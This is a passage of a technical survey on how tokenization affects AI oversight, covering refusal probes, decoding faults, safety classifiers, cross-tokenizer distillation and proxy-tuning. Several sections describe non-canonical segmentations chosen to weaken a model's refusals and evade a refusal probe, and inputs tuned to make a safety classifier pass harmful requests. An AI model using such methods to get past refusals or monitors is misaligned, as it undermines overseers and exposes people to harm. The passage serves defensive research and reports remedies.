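Wolf and colleagues compared the effect on meaning with the effect on trained behaviour by fitting two probes to the activations of OLMo 2 7B's chat version. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from benign ones just before the model answers. The other probe sorts harmful requests into six topics. The researchers trained both probes only on canonical prompts and tested them on 63 new harmful requests.

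| Probe | Accuracy on canonical prompts | Accuracy after many random cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 60.3% |
| Topic | 76.2% | 57.1% |

Always guessing the most common topic would score 35%, so a good deal of topic information survives, but not all of it. The random cuts alone do not sharply separate meaning from behaviour. Segmentations chosen to weaken the model's refusals give better evidence. They do weaken refusals, and compared with random cuts they lower the refusal probe's accuracy further without lowering the topic probe's. The refusal probe is in effect a small safety classifier that reads activations. Wolf and colleagues did not test separate classifiers that read text.

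Further training removes most of this weakness. Wolf and colleagues trained the model to respond to re-cut prompts the way the original model responds to prompts with standard tokenization. The old refusal probe then detected between 79% and 98% of the harmful requests when the segmentations were deliberately chosen, depending on the training method. The training data had to include harmful requests, and the models lost some accuracy on general benchmarks.

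This training re-cut only the prompts. Wolf and colleagues prove that randomly re-cutting the answers too raises the lowest loss a model can reach, because the model must then predict arbitrary cuts. Models trained heavily on re-cut answers began to write non-canonical tokens, at rates of 42% to 92% per token. With re-cut prompts alone, the rate stayed below 0.1%.

### Tokens that do not decode to valid text

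Decoding discards the boundaries between tokens, and sometimes it also damages the text. When a token ends partway through a character, a streaming program can wait for the missing bytes, but the model may never produce them.

UTF-8 is the standard way to store characters as bytes. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that any vocabulary with at least one token that is not valid UTF-8 can produce invalid sequences, because that token alone is an invalid sequence. The result applies to the tokenizers of OpenAI's models, Qwen and Llama 3, which build tokens from bytes. It also applies to those of Gemma and Mistral, which build tokens from whole characters but keep single-byte tokens for rare characters.

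A second theorem concerns decoding in pieces. For two token sequences a and b, it is not generally true that

dec(a + b) = dec(a) + dec(b)

where the plus sign means joining end to end, and dec includes reading the bytes as characters. Firestone and colleagues give the example of the logical symbol "∀", which has three bytes. A tokenizer may put the first two in one token and the third in another. Together they decode to "∀", but neither is a character by itself. A program that decodes them separately has to stop with an error, drop the bytes or insert a replacement character, usually "�". Joining the results afterwards does not bring the symbol back.

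This has caused faults in widely used software. A user of Hugging Face's program for serving models reported missing and garbled characters in streamed text, and vLLM, SGLang and OpenLLM had similar problems with the same cause. They all fix this by keeping the original tokens and releasing text only when its last character is complete.

SynCode, a program that forces a model's output to follow a formal grammar, had a more serious fault because it checked characters instead of bytes. In a test that asked for a single emoji, it crashed on all 100 examples. After Firestone and colleagues rewrote it to check bytes, it crashed on none, and the model chose the right emoji in 62% of cases.

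For an overseer, a replacement character is worse than a lost token boundary. Different invalid bytes can all turn into the same "�", so nobody can recover the originals from the text. The replacement can also differ in length from the bytes it replaces, which shifts the byte offsets that programs use to align two tokenizers. Dropping the invalid bytes is no safer, and the Unicode standard strongly discourages it, because the text on either side can join up and take on a new meaning.

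### What an overseer loses by re-tokenizing

A classifier that only judges whether a text is harmful loses little by re-tokenizing it, because the user also reads text and the classifier was trained on canonical tokens. It may even recognize a harmful request that reached the overseen model in an unusual segmentation. But it cannot detect that the segmentation was unusual, so it misses a sign that the overseen model is less likely to refuse. A service can prevent unusual segmentations in prompts by accepting only text, which its own tokenizer then splits. The model can still generate answers in a non-canonical tokenization.

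Re-tokenizing is riskier when the overseer tries to reconstruct what happened inside the overseen model. Suppose an investigator feeds a saved transcript into a copy of the model to read its activations or logprobs. If the transcript contains only text, the copy processes enc(dec(s)), which may differ from the token sequence s that the original processed. Judging by the median in Wolf and colleagues' tests, one different cut will usually matter little. But the "river" example shows that it can occasionally matter a great deal, and the investigator can't tell from the transcript which case applies.

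The simplest remedy is to save the token ids with the text. Chatzi and colleagues found that the providers of GPT-5 mini, Gemini and Claude return only text and a token count. In such cases, an overseer with the right tokenizer can compare that count with the length of the text's canonical tokenization. A difference proves that the output was non-canonical, but a non-canonical output can also have the same count.

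An operator who controls the overseen model can also prevent non-canonical output. At each step, the sampling program rules out any token that would break the canonical tokenization and scales up the probabilities of the rest. For byte-pair encoding, the program only has to check each candidate against the previous token. In Chatzi and colleagues' tests, this took about as long as normal generation and usually lowered quality only slightly. For German translations by Qwen2.5 7B, the quality score fell from 0.73 to 0.71.

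### Can a different tokenizer protect an overseer?

A mismatch might also help, if inputs that mislead one classifier fail against another that splits them into different tokens. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested 50 inputs tuned to make a classifier based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, pass harmful requests as safe. None changed the verdict of Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from another model family, though some lowered its score, in one case from about 0.99 to 0.81. With only 50 inputs, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, and the test did not include inputs tuned against both classifiers at once.

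Leong suggests that the difference in tokenizers may be a cause. Llama Guard's tokenizer produces about 1.73 times as many tokens as DeBERTa's for the same text, so 20 DeBERTa tokens become roughly 35. A change that works at one classifier's token boundaries might therefore have a different effect at the other's. But Leong measured the ratio on random token sequences, not the tuned inputs, and did not test whether the tokenizer difference explains the result.

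Another of Leong's experiments counts against this explanation. Inputs tuned against one version of a larger DeBERTa model also transferred poorly to versions saved at other points in its training, which use the same tokenizer. Of the 28 cases in which the other version had originally recognized the request as harmful, the tuned input changed its verdict in only two. This is also about 7%, so the data do not show that a different tokenizer adds any protection. Llama Guard also differs from DeBERTa in size, design and training data, and any of these differences could keep the two from making the same mistakes. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers would have to train the same classifier twice with different tokenizers and test how well tuned inputs transfer between the two versions.

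## Training a student from a teacher with a different tokenizer

A safety classifier judges what another model writes, but a teacher model has a stronger influence because developers use its judgements to train the other model. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually to get a small, cheap model with some of a large one's abilities.

The teacher can supervise through text alone, by writing answers for the student to copy, but supervision through probabilities is much more detailed. At every position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it scores both the token that comes next and every alternative. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so the scores apply to situations the student actually gets into, including its own mistakes.

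### The loss and its two conditions

Let q_i be the teacher's probabilities for the token at position i, and p_i the student's. Training adjusts the student to reduce

L = Σ_i D(q_i ‖ p_i)

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping q and p gives the reverse KL, which mainly penalizes the student for favouring tokens that the teacher finds improbable.

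Each term in the loss compares q(v) with p(v), so the two models need a common vocabulary and matching positions, which models with different tokenizers lack. Aligning the models at shared byte offsets provides the matching positions, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle the vocabulary.

### One prediction under four methods

Suppose the teacher gives "monitoring" a probability of 0.5, "monitor" 0.3 and "model" 0.2. The student's vocabulary lacks "monitoring" and "model", so it has to write them as "monitor" + "ing" and "mo" + "del". A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would start with "monitor" 80% of the time and "mo" 20%. The table shows what each method would train the student to predict.

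| Method | Prediction with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Rank matching (ULD) | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on any three tokens |
| Shared tokens only | "monitor" 1 |
| Hybrid (GOLD) | "monitor" 0.3, with 0.5 and 0.2 on any two other tokens |
| Byte-prefix marginalization | "monitor" 0.8, "mo" 0.2 |

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), from 2024, is the oldest of the four. It sorts both models' probabilities from largest to smallest and adds up the differences at each rank, regardless of which tokens the probabilities belong to. A student that gives "del" 0.5, "ing" 0.3 and "mo" 0.2 has a loss of zero, although it would usually begin a word with "del" or "ing". The perfect student has a loss of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6. At best, rank matching conveys how certain the student should be.

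Keeping only the tokens in both vocabularies leaves "monitor" and discards 0.7 of the teacher's probability. According to Wang and colleagues, SimCT, a 2026 method, works roughly like this, but it also compares the models on some short continuations that both tokenizers can express. It rescales the remaining probability to add up to 1, so the student in this example would never learn about "model".

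GOLD, the method from Hugging Face's post on distillation between model families, compares shared tokens directly and matches the rest by rank. It gets "monitor" wrong because the teacher's 0.3 is the probability of that whole word only, excluding "monitoring". It also assigns the remaining 0.7 to arbitrary tokens.

Byte-prefix marginalization (BPM), which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, passes each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that it begins with. If φ(w) is that student token for a teacher token w, the target for a student token u is

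t(u) = Σ q(w), summed over all w with φ(w) = u

The teacher tokens "monitoring" and "monitor" both map to the student token "monitor", and "model" maps to "mo". If a teacher token does not begin with any student token, its probability goes into a residual category, so the probabilities still sum to 1. The mapping depends only on the two vocabularies, so a program can compute it once before training.

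After writing "monitor", the student may be partway through the teacher's token "monitoring". BPM then keeps only the teacher tokens that begin with "monitor" and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The continuation "ing" gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the remaining 0.375 is residual, for the cases in which the teacher's token ends after "monitor".

The same formula works less well after "mo". All three teacher tokens begin with those letters, so the formula gives "del" only 0.2. But a student that has written "mo" as a token can't be writing "monitor", which it would have written as a single token, so "del" should get 1. The formula accounts for the letters written so far but not for how the student split them into tokens. The effect is probably small, because the split tokens in the experiments were often numbers, which the student writes one digit at a time.

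### When the missing tokens are numbers

Real vocabularies can differ in important tokens. *X-Token* (Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues, 2026) studied a Llama 3.2 student with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen3 teacher with 4 billion. Llama's vocabulary has 1,100 tokens for two- and three-digit numbers, while Qwen's tokenizer splits every number into single digits. None of the 1,100 tokens has a match in Qwen's vocabulary, so GOLD pairs them by rank with unrelated tokens. The direct comparison of shared tokens does further damage. It raises the probabilities of those tokens, which lowers the probabilities of the number tokens because a model's probabilities add up to 1.

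On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 10.25% after further training without a teacher. It scored only 2.56% after training with GOLD and the Qwen teacher, although the teacher scores 84.61%. The same GOLD run raised the student's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 40.5% to 42.6%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop on GSM8K.

X-Token avoids this by linking each student token to the teacher's tokens for the same text. For example, it links "201" to "2", "0" and "1", with weights of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 before rescaling. The first piece gets the most weight because the teacher predicts it next. One variant, P-KL, uses these weights to convert the student's whole prediction into the teacher's vocabulary and computes the KL divergence there. It raised the GSM8K score to 15.54%, compared with 12.89% when the student learned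 from a 3-billion-parameter Llama teacher, which shares the student's tokenizer but is weaker at mathematics.

The other variant, H-KL, keeps GOLD's division into shared and unshared tokens but adds near matches, such as "Hundreds" with "Hund". It was the better variant when the teacher was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, whose vocabulary contains the same numbers as Llama's. Choosing the wrong variant lowered the average score over five benchmarks by 3.55 points with the Qwen teacher and 1.68 with Phi. Sreenivas and colleagues choose by checking whether the important tokens are shared, so the developer has to know which tokens are important. When they are shared, X-Token hardly improves on GOLD. In shorter training runs, it scored 0.04 points higher with one such teacher-student pair and 0.13 higher with another.

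X-Token's links start from the student's tokens, so they help most where the student's tokens are longer than the teacher's. In the "monitoring" example, the teacher's token is longer, and the rules link no student token to it.

### One probability for each chunk

Approximate likelihood matching (ALM), the method of Minixhofer and colleagues, does not translate between vocabularies. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same chunk of actual text. With P_T for the teacher's probability, P_S for the student's, and a temperature setting left out, the loss for a chunk is

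f(P_T ‖ P_S) + f(1 − P_T ‖ 1 − P_S)

where f is a divergence term such as the one inside the KL sum. Suppose the text says "monitoring". The teacher's probability is 0.5. If the student gives "monitor" 0.4 and then "ing" 0.5, its probability for the chunk is 0.2, and training pushes it up towards 0.5.

The drawback is that the probabilities of all alternatives to the actual text are lumped together. The student learns that "monitoring" should have a probability of 0.5, but not that "model" is a reasonable alternative and "banana" is not. Minixhofer and colleagues point out that the teacher provides one number per chunk, whereas in ordinary distillation it provides one for every vocabulary entry at every token. To compensate, they sometimes also train the student's activations to resemble the teacher's. They found this particularly useful in some cases where both models have the same underlying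 architecture.

A subtler problem is tokenization bias, which means that a token can reveal something about the text after it. Suppose the text says "monitor the". The teacher gives "monitor" a probability of 0.3, because it has a separate token for "monitoring". A perfect student without that token gives "monitor" 0.8, because "ing" may still follow. ALM would penalize the student for this difference even though its predictions are correct. Multiplying each probability by the chance that the next token starts with a space or another mark that ends a word corrects for this. If the teacher always continues "monitor" with a space, its probability stays at 0.3. If the student does so with probability 0.375, its probability becomes 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3.

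ALM's gains in large-to-small distillation were modest. Minixhofer and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model, built on Llama 3.1, into the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Averaged over GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, the teacher scored 74.6%. The student scored 51.7% with plain fine-tuning on worked solutions and 53.3% when ALM was added. Two older methods scored lower than plain fine-tuning. DSKD, which maps both models into a common internal space, reached 50.3%, and MinED, which pairs tokens with similar spelling, reached 49.8%.

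### Converting the teacher to bytes and back

All the tokenizers discussed here can represent text as bytes, so another approach is to turn the teacher into a model that predicts bytes. The probability that a text begins with certain bytes is the sum of the probabilities of all teacher token sequences that cover them. In the example, all three tokens begin with "mo", so "mo" has probability 1, and "mon" has probability 0.8. After "mo", the next byte is therefore "n" with probability 0.8 and "d" with probability 0.2.

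Converting byte probabilities into probabilities for the student's tokens is harder. Multiplying the probabilities of the letters gives 0.8 for "monitor" and 1 for "mo", which add up to more than 1. The student writes the token "mo" only when the text does not go on to spell "monitor", so the correct value for "mo" is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025) proved in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* that a chain of such subtractions gives the exact probability of any token sequence, provided that both tokenizers use byte-pair encoding and the teacher writes only canonical tokens. In this example, their method agrees with BPM on the first token but gives "del" a probability of 1 after "mo", where BPM's formula gives 0.2.

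The exact method works backwards through the student's merge rules, and in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of rules. Phan and colleagues therefore provide an approximation that follows only the more likely continuations. It takes about half a second per candidate token, so they scored just five candidates per position, in advance, for 7,500 training problems. On-policy distillation would be much slower, since scoring one candidate at every position of a 15,000-token answer would take about two hours if the evaluations ran one after another.

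Using only five candidates raised the Gemma 2 student's GSM8K score from 52.3% to 55.6%, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model as the teacher. ALM raised the score to 53.5%, while ULD lowered it to 48.2% and fine-tuning on the answers alone lowered it to 47.9%.

The exact conversion takes little compute when the student's vocabulary consists of the earliest merges in the teacher's, because the number of teacher runs per token then no longer depends on vocabulary size. Phan and colleagues cut the vocabulary of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student from about 152,000 tokens to its first 32,000 merges, which reduced its memory use by 12%. After distillation it scored 63.0% on GSM8K, compared with 63.2% for a student with the full vocabulary. A developer who designs a student's tokenizer from scratch can therefore avoid most of the problem.

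Byte-Level Distillation (BLD) skips the conversion back to tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (Singh, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds ten small output layers to the student to predict the next ten bytes. The student learns from the teacher's byte probabilities through these layers, and the developer removes them after training. One weakness is that the ten layers work in parallel. The teacher's probability for the third byte depends on the first two, but the student's third layer has to predict it without those two bytes as input.

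Singh and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B the tokenizer of Qwen2 and distilled the original model into the altered one. The model trained with BLD came close to the original on several knowledge tests, but it scored 30.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The original scored 66.3%, and the models trained with MinED and ALM scored 62.8% and 58.5%. Byte-level conversion can also combine models while they generate text, which the next section covers.

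### Three teachers and one student

Wang and colleagues tested BPM on-policy with three teachers: Qwen3-32B, Z.ai's GLM-Z1-9B and MiniMax-M2.7. The student was always Qwen3.5-2B, which reasons before it answers. The student wrote answers to 20,000 problems, half in mathematics and half in programming, and the teacher scored every token. The table gives the average success rate in percent on six benchmarks, with eight attempts per problem. The student scored 24.7% before training. SeqKD trains the student on answers the teacher wrote, while the other methods use the teacher's probabilities.

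| Method | Qwen3-32B | GLM-Z1-9B | MiniMax-M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 67.4 | 63.0 | 65.4 |
| SimCT | 35.3 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| ULD | 25.1 | 34.2 | 32.8 |
| GOLD | 29.7 | 33.0 | 27.5 |
| SeqKD | 33.8 | 34.9 | 26.4 |
| BPM, default divergence | 35.8 | 38.6 | 33.8 |
| BPM, best divergence | 39.0 | 41.5 | 38.7 |

At its best, BPM beat the strongest alternative by 3.7, 6.6 and 5.9 points. It closed 33.5%, 43.9% and 34.4% of the gap between student and teacher, while the strongest alternatives closed between 19.9% and 26.6%.

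These margins somewhat overstate BPM's advantage. Wang and colleagues trained BPM with three divergences and report the best result, which came from the ordinary KL divergence for all three teachers, but they used only the published losses for the other methods. With the default divergence, a symmetrical mixture of the KL and reverse KL, BPM's lead shrinks to 0.5, 3.7 and 1.0 points. When the researchers generated new answers for the MiniMax pair, the default version scored 0.2 points below ULD. They also trained each version only once, so the differences are partly due to chance.

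A fairer comparison pairs methods with similar divergences. SimCT uses the reverse KL, and BPM with nearly the same divergence beats it by 1.5, 10.5 and 3.5 points. GOLD, for the shared tokens, uses a mixture like BPM's default, and the default BPM beats it by 5.6 to 6.3 points. So translating the probabilities seems to help, although the choice of divergence matters about as much.

Wang and colleagues report that BPM's target is exact at more than 99% of positions. This assumes that the student's tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, which byte-pair encoding usually does, but not always. The figure also depends on how similar the tokenizers are. In text written by the students, one student token corresponded to exactly one teacher token at 99.65% of positions for the Qwen teacher, 93.68% for GLM and 94.75% for MiniMax. A student with a much coarser tokenizer than its teacher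 would need the approximate part of the method more often.

The experiments also show that how well a teacher predicts a student's text is a poor measure of the student's progress. With the GLM teacher, the SimCT student had degenerated furthest into repetition, yet its text was the easiest for the teacher to predict, at 0.155 bits per byte compared with 0.250 for the default BPM student. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a student can look closer to the teacher as it gets worse. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured how well each student predicts the teacher's text, which repetition does not improve. BPM narrowly did best among the trained students on this measure, but with the other two teachers it did no better than the untrained student.

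### Failures at a few decisive positions

BPM's basic formula went badly wrong at two rare kinds of position. One is the tag that separates the student's reasoning from its answer. The tag is a single token in the student's vocabulary, but the GLM teacher's tokenizer splits it into three: the opening bracket with a slash, the word "think", and a token that starts with the closing bracket. The formula uses only the teacher's prediction for its next token, and almost no teacher token contains the whole tag. The student's tag therefore gets a target close to zero, which trains the student never to stop reasoning.

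BPM corrects this by multiplying the teacher's probabilities along the three tokens. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the first piece has a probability of 0.7, the second 0.9, and the chance that the third token starts with the closing bracket is 0.95. The tag then gets 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.60, and BPM subtracts the same amount elsewhere to keep the total at 1. This is a lower bound on the tag's probability, because the teacher could also produce the same characters through other tokens. Together, these corrections and the positions that BPM has to skip affect less than 1% of the text.

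A similar problem arises at the end of the answer. GLM's published settings name an end-of-text token, but in conversations the model ends its turn with the marker that opens the user's turn. A program that relied on the settings would look for a token the teacher does not use, and the student would get no signal about when to stop. BPM collects all the teacher's stop tokens from several files and maps them to the student's own. Before training, the student hit the length limit on 97% of its attempts at the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest. After training with BPM, this fell to 34% with the Qwen teacher, 8% with GLM, and 62% with MiniMax, which often hits the limit itself.

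The other failure concerned indentation, which decides how a Python program runs. In the run with the GLM teacher, the student's programs improved at first, but late in training the share that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, and 84% had indentation errors. In one example the algorithm was correct, but the indentation drifted from five spaces to seven, eight and nine. The student's performance in mathematics stayed stable throughout.

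Wang and colleagues traced this to positions where the student's token consists only of spaces or tabs. At most positions, the probability the teacher puts on a different token reflects a preference for different text, but at these positions it largely reflects how the teacher's tokenizer groups spaces. BPM passed this on to the student as if it indicated how far to indent. The fix is to leave these positions, about 3.5% of those in code, out of the loss. An otherwise identical run that did so had no indentation errors of this kind. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not prevent the decline.

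SimCT, ULD and GOLD did not collapse this way, so a more faithful translation caused a failure that cruder methods avoided. In both cases, an average over all positions would have looked fine. A developer who distils between tokenizers has to test behaviours that depend on rare tokens, such as stopping, indentation and arithmetic.

### What text alone would lose

A teacher behind an API often provides only text, so it helps to know how much its probabilities would add. In Wang and colleagues' table, SeqKD, which trains only on the teacher's text, trails the best version of BPM by 5.2, 6.6 and 12.3 points. But it beats every other method with the GLM teacher, and beats ULD and GOLD with the Qwen teacher. Probabilities that are badly translated between tokenizers can therefore be less useful than the teacher's text alone.

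The comparison does not isolate the effect of the probabilities, because SeqKD is also off-policy. Its student learns from text the teacher wrote and never gets corrections to its own. BPM's advantage could come from this difference as much as from the probabilities. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one student on the teacher's answers alone and another on the same answers with the teacher's probabilities added.

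*TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) comes closer to such a test. It removes the tokenizer mismatch by giving the student the teacher's vocabulary. For each new token, the method finds the most similar old token, based on which tokens tend to appear together, and copies its vector. About 5,000 steps of further training then restore around 98% of the student's performance, after which ordinary distillation works. The students were two sizes of Pythia, a series of open research models, and the teacher was Qwen2 7B. The table shows average scores in percent on six tests of common sense and reading comprehension, without examples in the prompt.

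| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 56.1 |
| Answers written by the teacher | 49.9 | 57.4 |
| Original answers from the training data | 53.1 | 61.1 |
| Original answers and the teacher's probabilities | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Li and colleagues report that students trained on the teacher's probabilities score 4.4 points higher than students trained on its text, averaged over both model sizes and over tests with and without examples. But the students that received probabilities also trained on the original answers, which account for most of the gain. Compared with training on those answers alone, adding the probabilities gains less than a point without examples in the prompt and about two points with five. When the teacher was the weaker Gemma 7B, the students did worse than with the original answers alone. The probabilities probably help, but these experiments suggest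 that they add a few points at most when good answers are already available. None of the experiments were on-policy, where the student trains on its own text. That text comes without a correct answer, so the teacher's probabilities should matter more.

### A solved problem or an open one

Singh and colleagues concluded that distillation between tokenizers is still an open problem, because no method they tested, including their own, was consistently best. Three months later, Wang and colleagues wrote that the translation "admits an exact solution" at the level of bytes. Their paper does not settle the matter, because it leaves out several of the strongest competing methods. The table shows which earlier methods each paper included in its main comparisons.

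| New method | ULD | GOLD | SimCT | ALM | DSKD | MinED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALM | | | | (itself) | yes | yes |
| Phan and colleagues' conversion | yes | | | yes | yes | |
| BLD | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| X-Token | yes | yes | | yes | | |
| BPM | yes | yes | yes | | | |

None of these papers compares BPM, X-Token, BLD and Phan and colleagues' conversion with one another, or BPM with ALM. Rankings from one paper cannot be applied to another, because ALM clearly beat ULD in Phan and colleagues' tests but did slightly worse than ULD on all three model pairs on which Sreenivas and colleagues tested both.

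The training set-up can also matter more than the method. Minixhofer and colleagues trained the whole model when they distilled the Llama mathematics model into Gemma 2, and plain fine-tuning scored 67.2% on GSM8K. Singh and colleagues repeated the distillation but trained only a small set of added weights, and plain fine-tuning scored 59.3%. That eight-point drop is larger than the three-point gap between the best and worst methods in Singh and colleagues' version, where BLD scored 62.6% and ALM 61.6%. On MATH, plain fine-tuning beat both BLD and ALM.

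Wang and colleagues' verdict is also about translating a teacher's probabilities, which BPM does almost exactly when the tokenizers are similar, while Singh and colleagues' is about how much the student learns. Most of the gap there remains, but the tokenizer mismatch is probably not the main reason. The Qwen teacher's tokenizer splits text almost exactly as the student's does, yet BPM closed less of the gap with Qwen than with GLM, whose tokenizer differs more. A 2-billion-parameter student may be too small to match such teachers, or may need more than 20,000 problems. To measure the effect of the mismatch itself, researchers would have to distil the same teacher into two copies of a student, one of which has the teacher's tokenizer.

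All these benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. They do not show whether a teacher's caution or refusals carry over to the student, or whether the student picks up unintended traits, which a later section discusses. The failures with numbers and indentation are a reason to test such behaviours directly, since a student's average score can rise while one ability collapses.

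## A small model that steers a large one by changing its next-token probabilities

A small model can correct a large one during generation without changing either model's weights, unlike distillation, which changes the student's. At each position, a program uses the small model's logits to adjust the large model's, then picks the next token from the adjusted logits. The overseer is the weaker of the two models, so it takes little compute to train or replace.

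### Adding the effect of tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, introduced the basic method, proxy-tuning. It needs two versions of a small model: M⁺, which developers have tuned for the desired behaviour, and the untuned M⁻. If s_M(v) is the large model's logit for token v, the steered probabilities are

p(v) = softmax[ s_M(v) + s_M⁺(v) − s_M⁻(v) ]

The offset s_M⁺(v) − s_M⁻(v) is how much tuning raised or lowered the small model's logit for v. Suppose a user makes a harmful request and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

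| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuned small model's logit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Untuned small model's logit | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Offset | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability before steering | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability after steering | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

Subtracting the untuned model's logits removes the preferences that the small model had before tuning, so only the effect of the tuning reaches the large model.

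Liu and colleagues steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 using the 7-billion-parameter chat and base versions. They compared the steered models with Meta's chat versions of the large models, which were tuned directly. On average across five measures, steering closed 91.1% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models at 13B, and 88.1% at 70B. The table shows the 70B results in percent. Higher is better on every measure except ToxiGen, which tests whether a model continues a list of hateful statements.

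| Measure | Tuned 7B alone | Untuned 70B | Steered 70B | Directly tuned 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (following instructions) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| ToxiGen (toxic continuations) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |

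The average hides large differences. Steering eliminated the toxic continuations but closed only about half of the gap in mathematics.

### What a weak overseer can correct

The offset is large only where tuning changed the small model's predictions. Liu and colleagues found that the tokens whose probability rose most on TruthfulQA were in phrases such as "I cannot provide" and "is a common myth". In mathematics, steering raised the probability of the chosen tokens by 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one answer is correct. They consider this consistent with the view that tuning affects reasoning and style more than knowledge.

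Refusals are therefore a favourable case, since a small model can learn to recognize and decline an openly harmful request. A subtle flaw in a long program is a harder case. If the small model cannot detect the flaw, its two versions will give similar logits, the offset will be close to zero, and the large model will write what it would have written anyway.

The results on ordinary programming tasks were also weak. A 7B model trained on code solved 68.9% of the problems in one benchmark and 53.6% in another. The 70B model it steered solved 70.7% and 50.6%, far below the 89.2% and 67.6% of a directly tuned 70B model. The steered 13B model did worse than the 7B model on both benchmarks.

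A confident large model can also outweigh the overseer's offset. In the three-token example, the offset multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by e⁴, or about 55. If the large model had scored "Sure" ten logits above "Sorry" instead of one, "Sure" would still lead by six after the offset, which is odds of about 400 to 1. An operator can strengthen the offset by multiplying it by a constant. On TruthfulQA, a larger constant made answers more truthful, but the share of informative answers peaked at a constant of 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that too much tuning makes the model decline to answer more often.

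### Two repairs for different vocabularies

Liu and colleagues require the small model to have the same vocabulary as the large model, but it need not come from the same family. Without a common vocabulary, the sum is undefined. Suppose the small model has no token for "Sorry" and writes it as "S" and "orry". Then s_M⁺("Sorry") and s_M⁻("Sorry") do not exist, and the logits for "S" cannot replace them, because "S" could also begin "Sure".

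*CoSteer* (2026), from the University of Science and Technology of China and Huawei, tests two ways around this. Its purpose is personalization, not safety. A small model on the user's device reads private data, such as the user's earlier writing, and steers a large model in the cloud that never receives the data. The small model needs no tuning, because the program runs it once with the private data and once without. In the simplest version of the method,

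p(v) ∝ p_L(v) × [ p_S(v | with data) / p_S(v | without data) ]^β

where p_L is the large model's probability, p_S the small model's, and β sets the strength. This is proxy-tuning's formula written with probabilities, except that the extra data takes the place of the tuning. The full version repeats the adjustment 20 times per token and limits how far the result can move from the large model's prediction.

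The first repair keeps only the tokens that both vocabularies contain. The program picks one of them and converts it to each model's own id. The second repair combines the models' probabilities for the next byte, plus an option meaning "the token ends here". When the program chooses that option, each model adds its own token for the bytes written so far. This seems to require that both vocabularies have a token for the same string, so the byte version may also depend on shared tokens.

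The researchers tested both repairs with Qwen2.5 1.5B steering Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell gives the ROUGE-1 and METEOR scores, which measure how closely the output matches a reference text.

| Set-up | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, with data | 39.8 / 27.8 | 23.1 / 12.9 | 22.9 / 17.1 |
| Large model alone, without data | 39.3 / 29.4 | 34.6 / 22.1 | 26.9 / 21.8 |
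| Steered, shared tokens | 41.8 / 31.8 | 33.7 / 23.2 | 25.0 / 21.1 |
| Steered, bytes | 42.8 / 32.0 | 33.6 / 23.5 | 23.3 / 20.1 |
| Large model alone, with data | 43.9 / 32.0 | 36.4 / 23.6 | 30.5 / 23.8 |

Both repairs helped with abstracts, gave mixed results for reviews and made topic writing worse. The mismatch is probably not the only reason for the poor results, because ROUGE-1 for topic writing also fell, from 27.6 to 25.9, when the same small model steered Qwen2.5 7B, which shares its tokenizer. METEOR, however, rose from 21.5 to 22.8.

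Qwen and Llama are also fairly easy to pair. Their vocabularies overlap only partly, but *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a study of mappings between models' internal vectors, reports that 92.5% of tokens matched exactly when aligned by position in the text, so the tokens that one vocabulary lacks are mostly uncommon. They can still matter, since they include Llama's tokens for two- and three-digit numbers. If it can use only shared tokens, Llama has to write such numbers one digit at a time, which its own tokenizer would never do.

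### Steering byte by byte

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) converts each model's token probabilities into next-byte probabilities, so the models need no tokens in common. Some distillation methods use the same kind of conversion. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) had already combined models this way, but more slowly. In a rough comparison on two different 7B models, the newer method generated 37.1 bytes per second and the older one 13.8.

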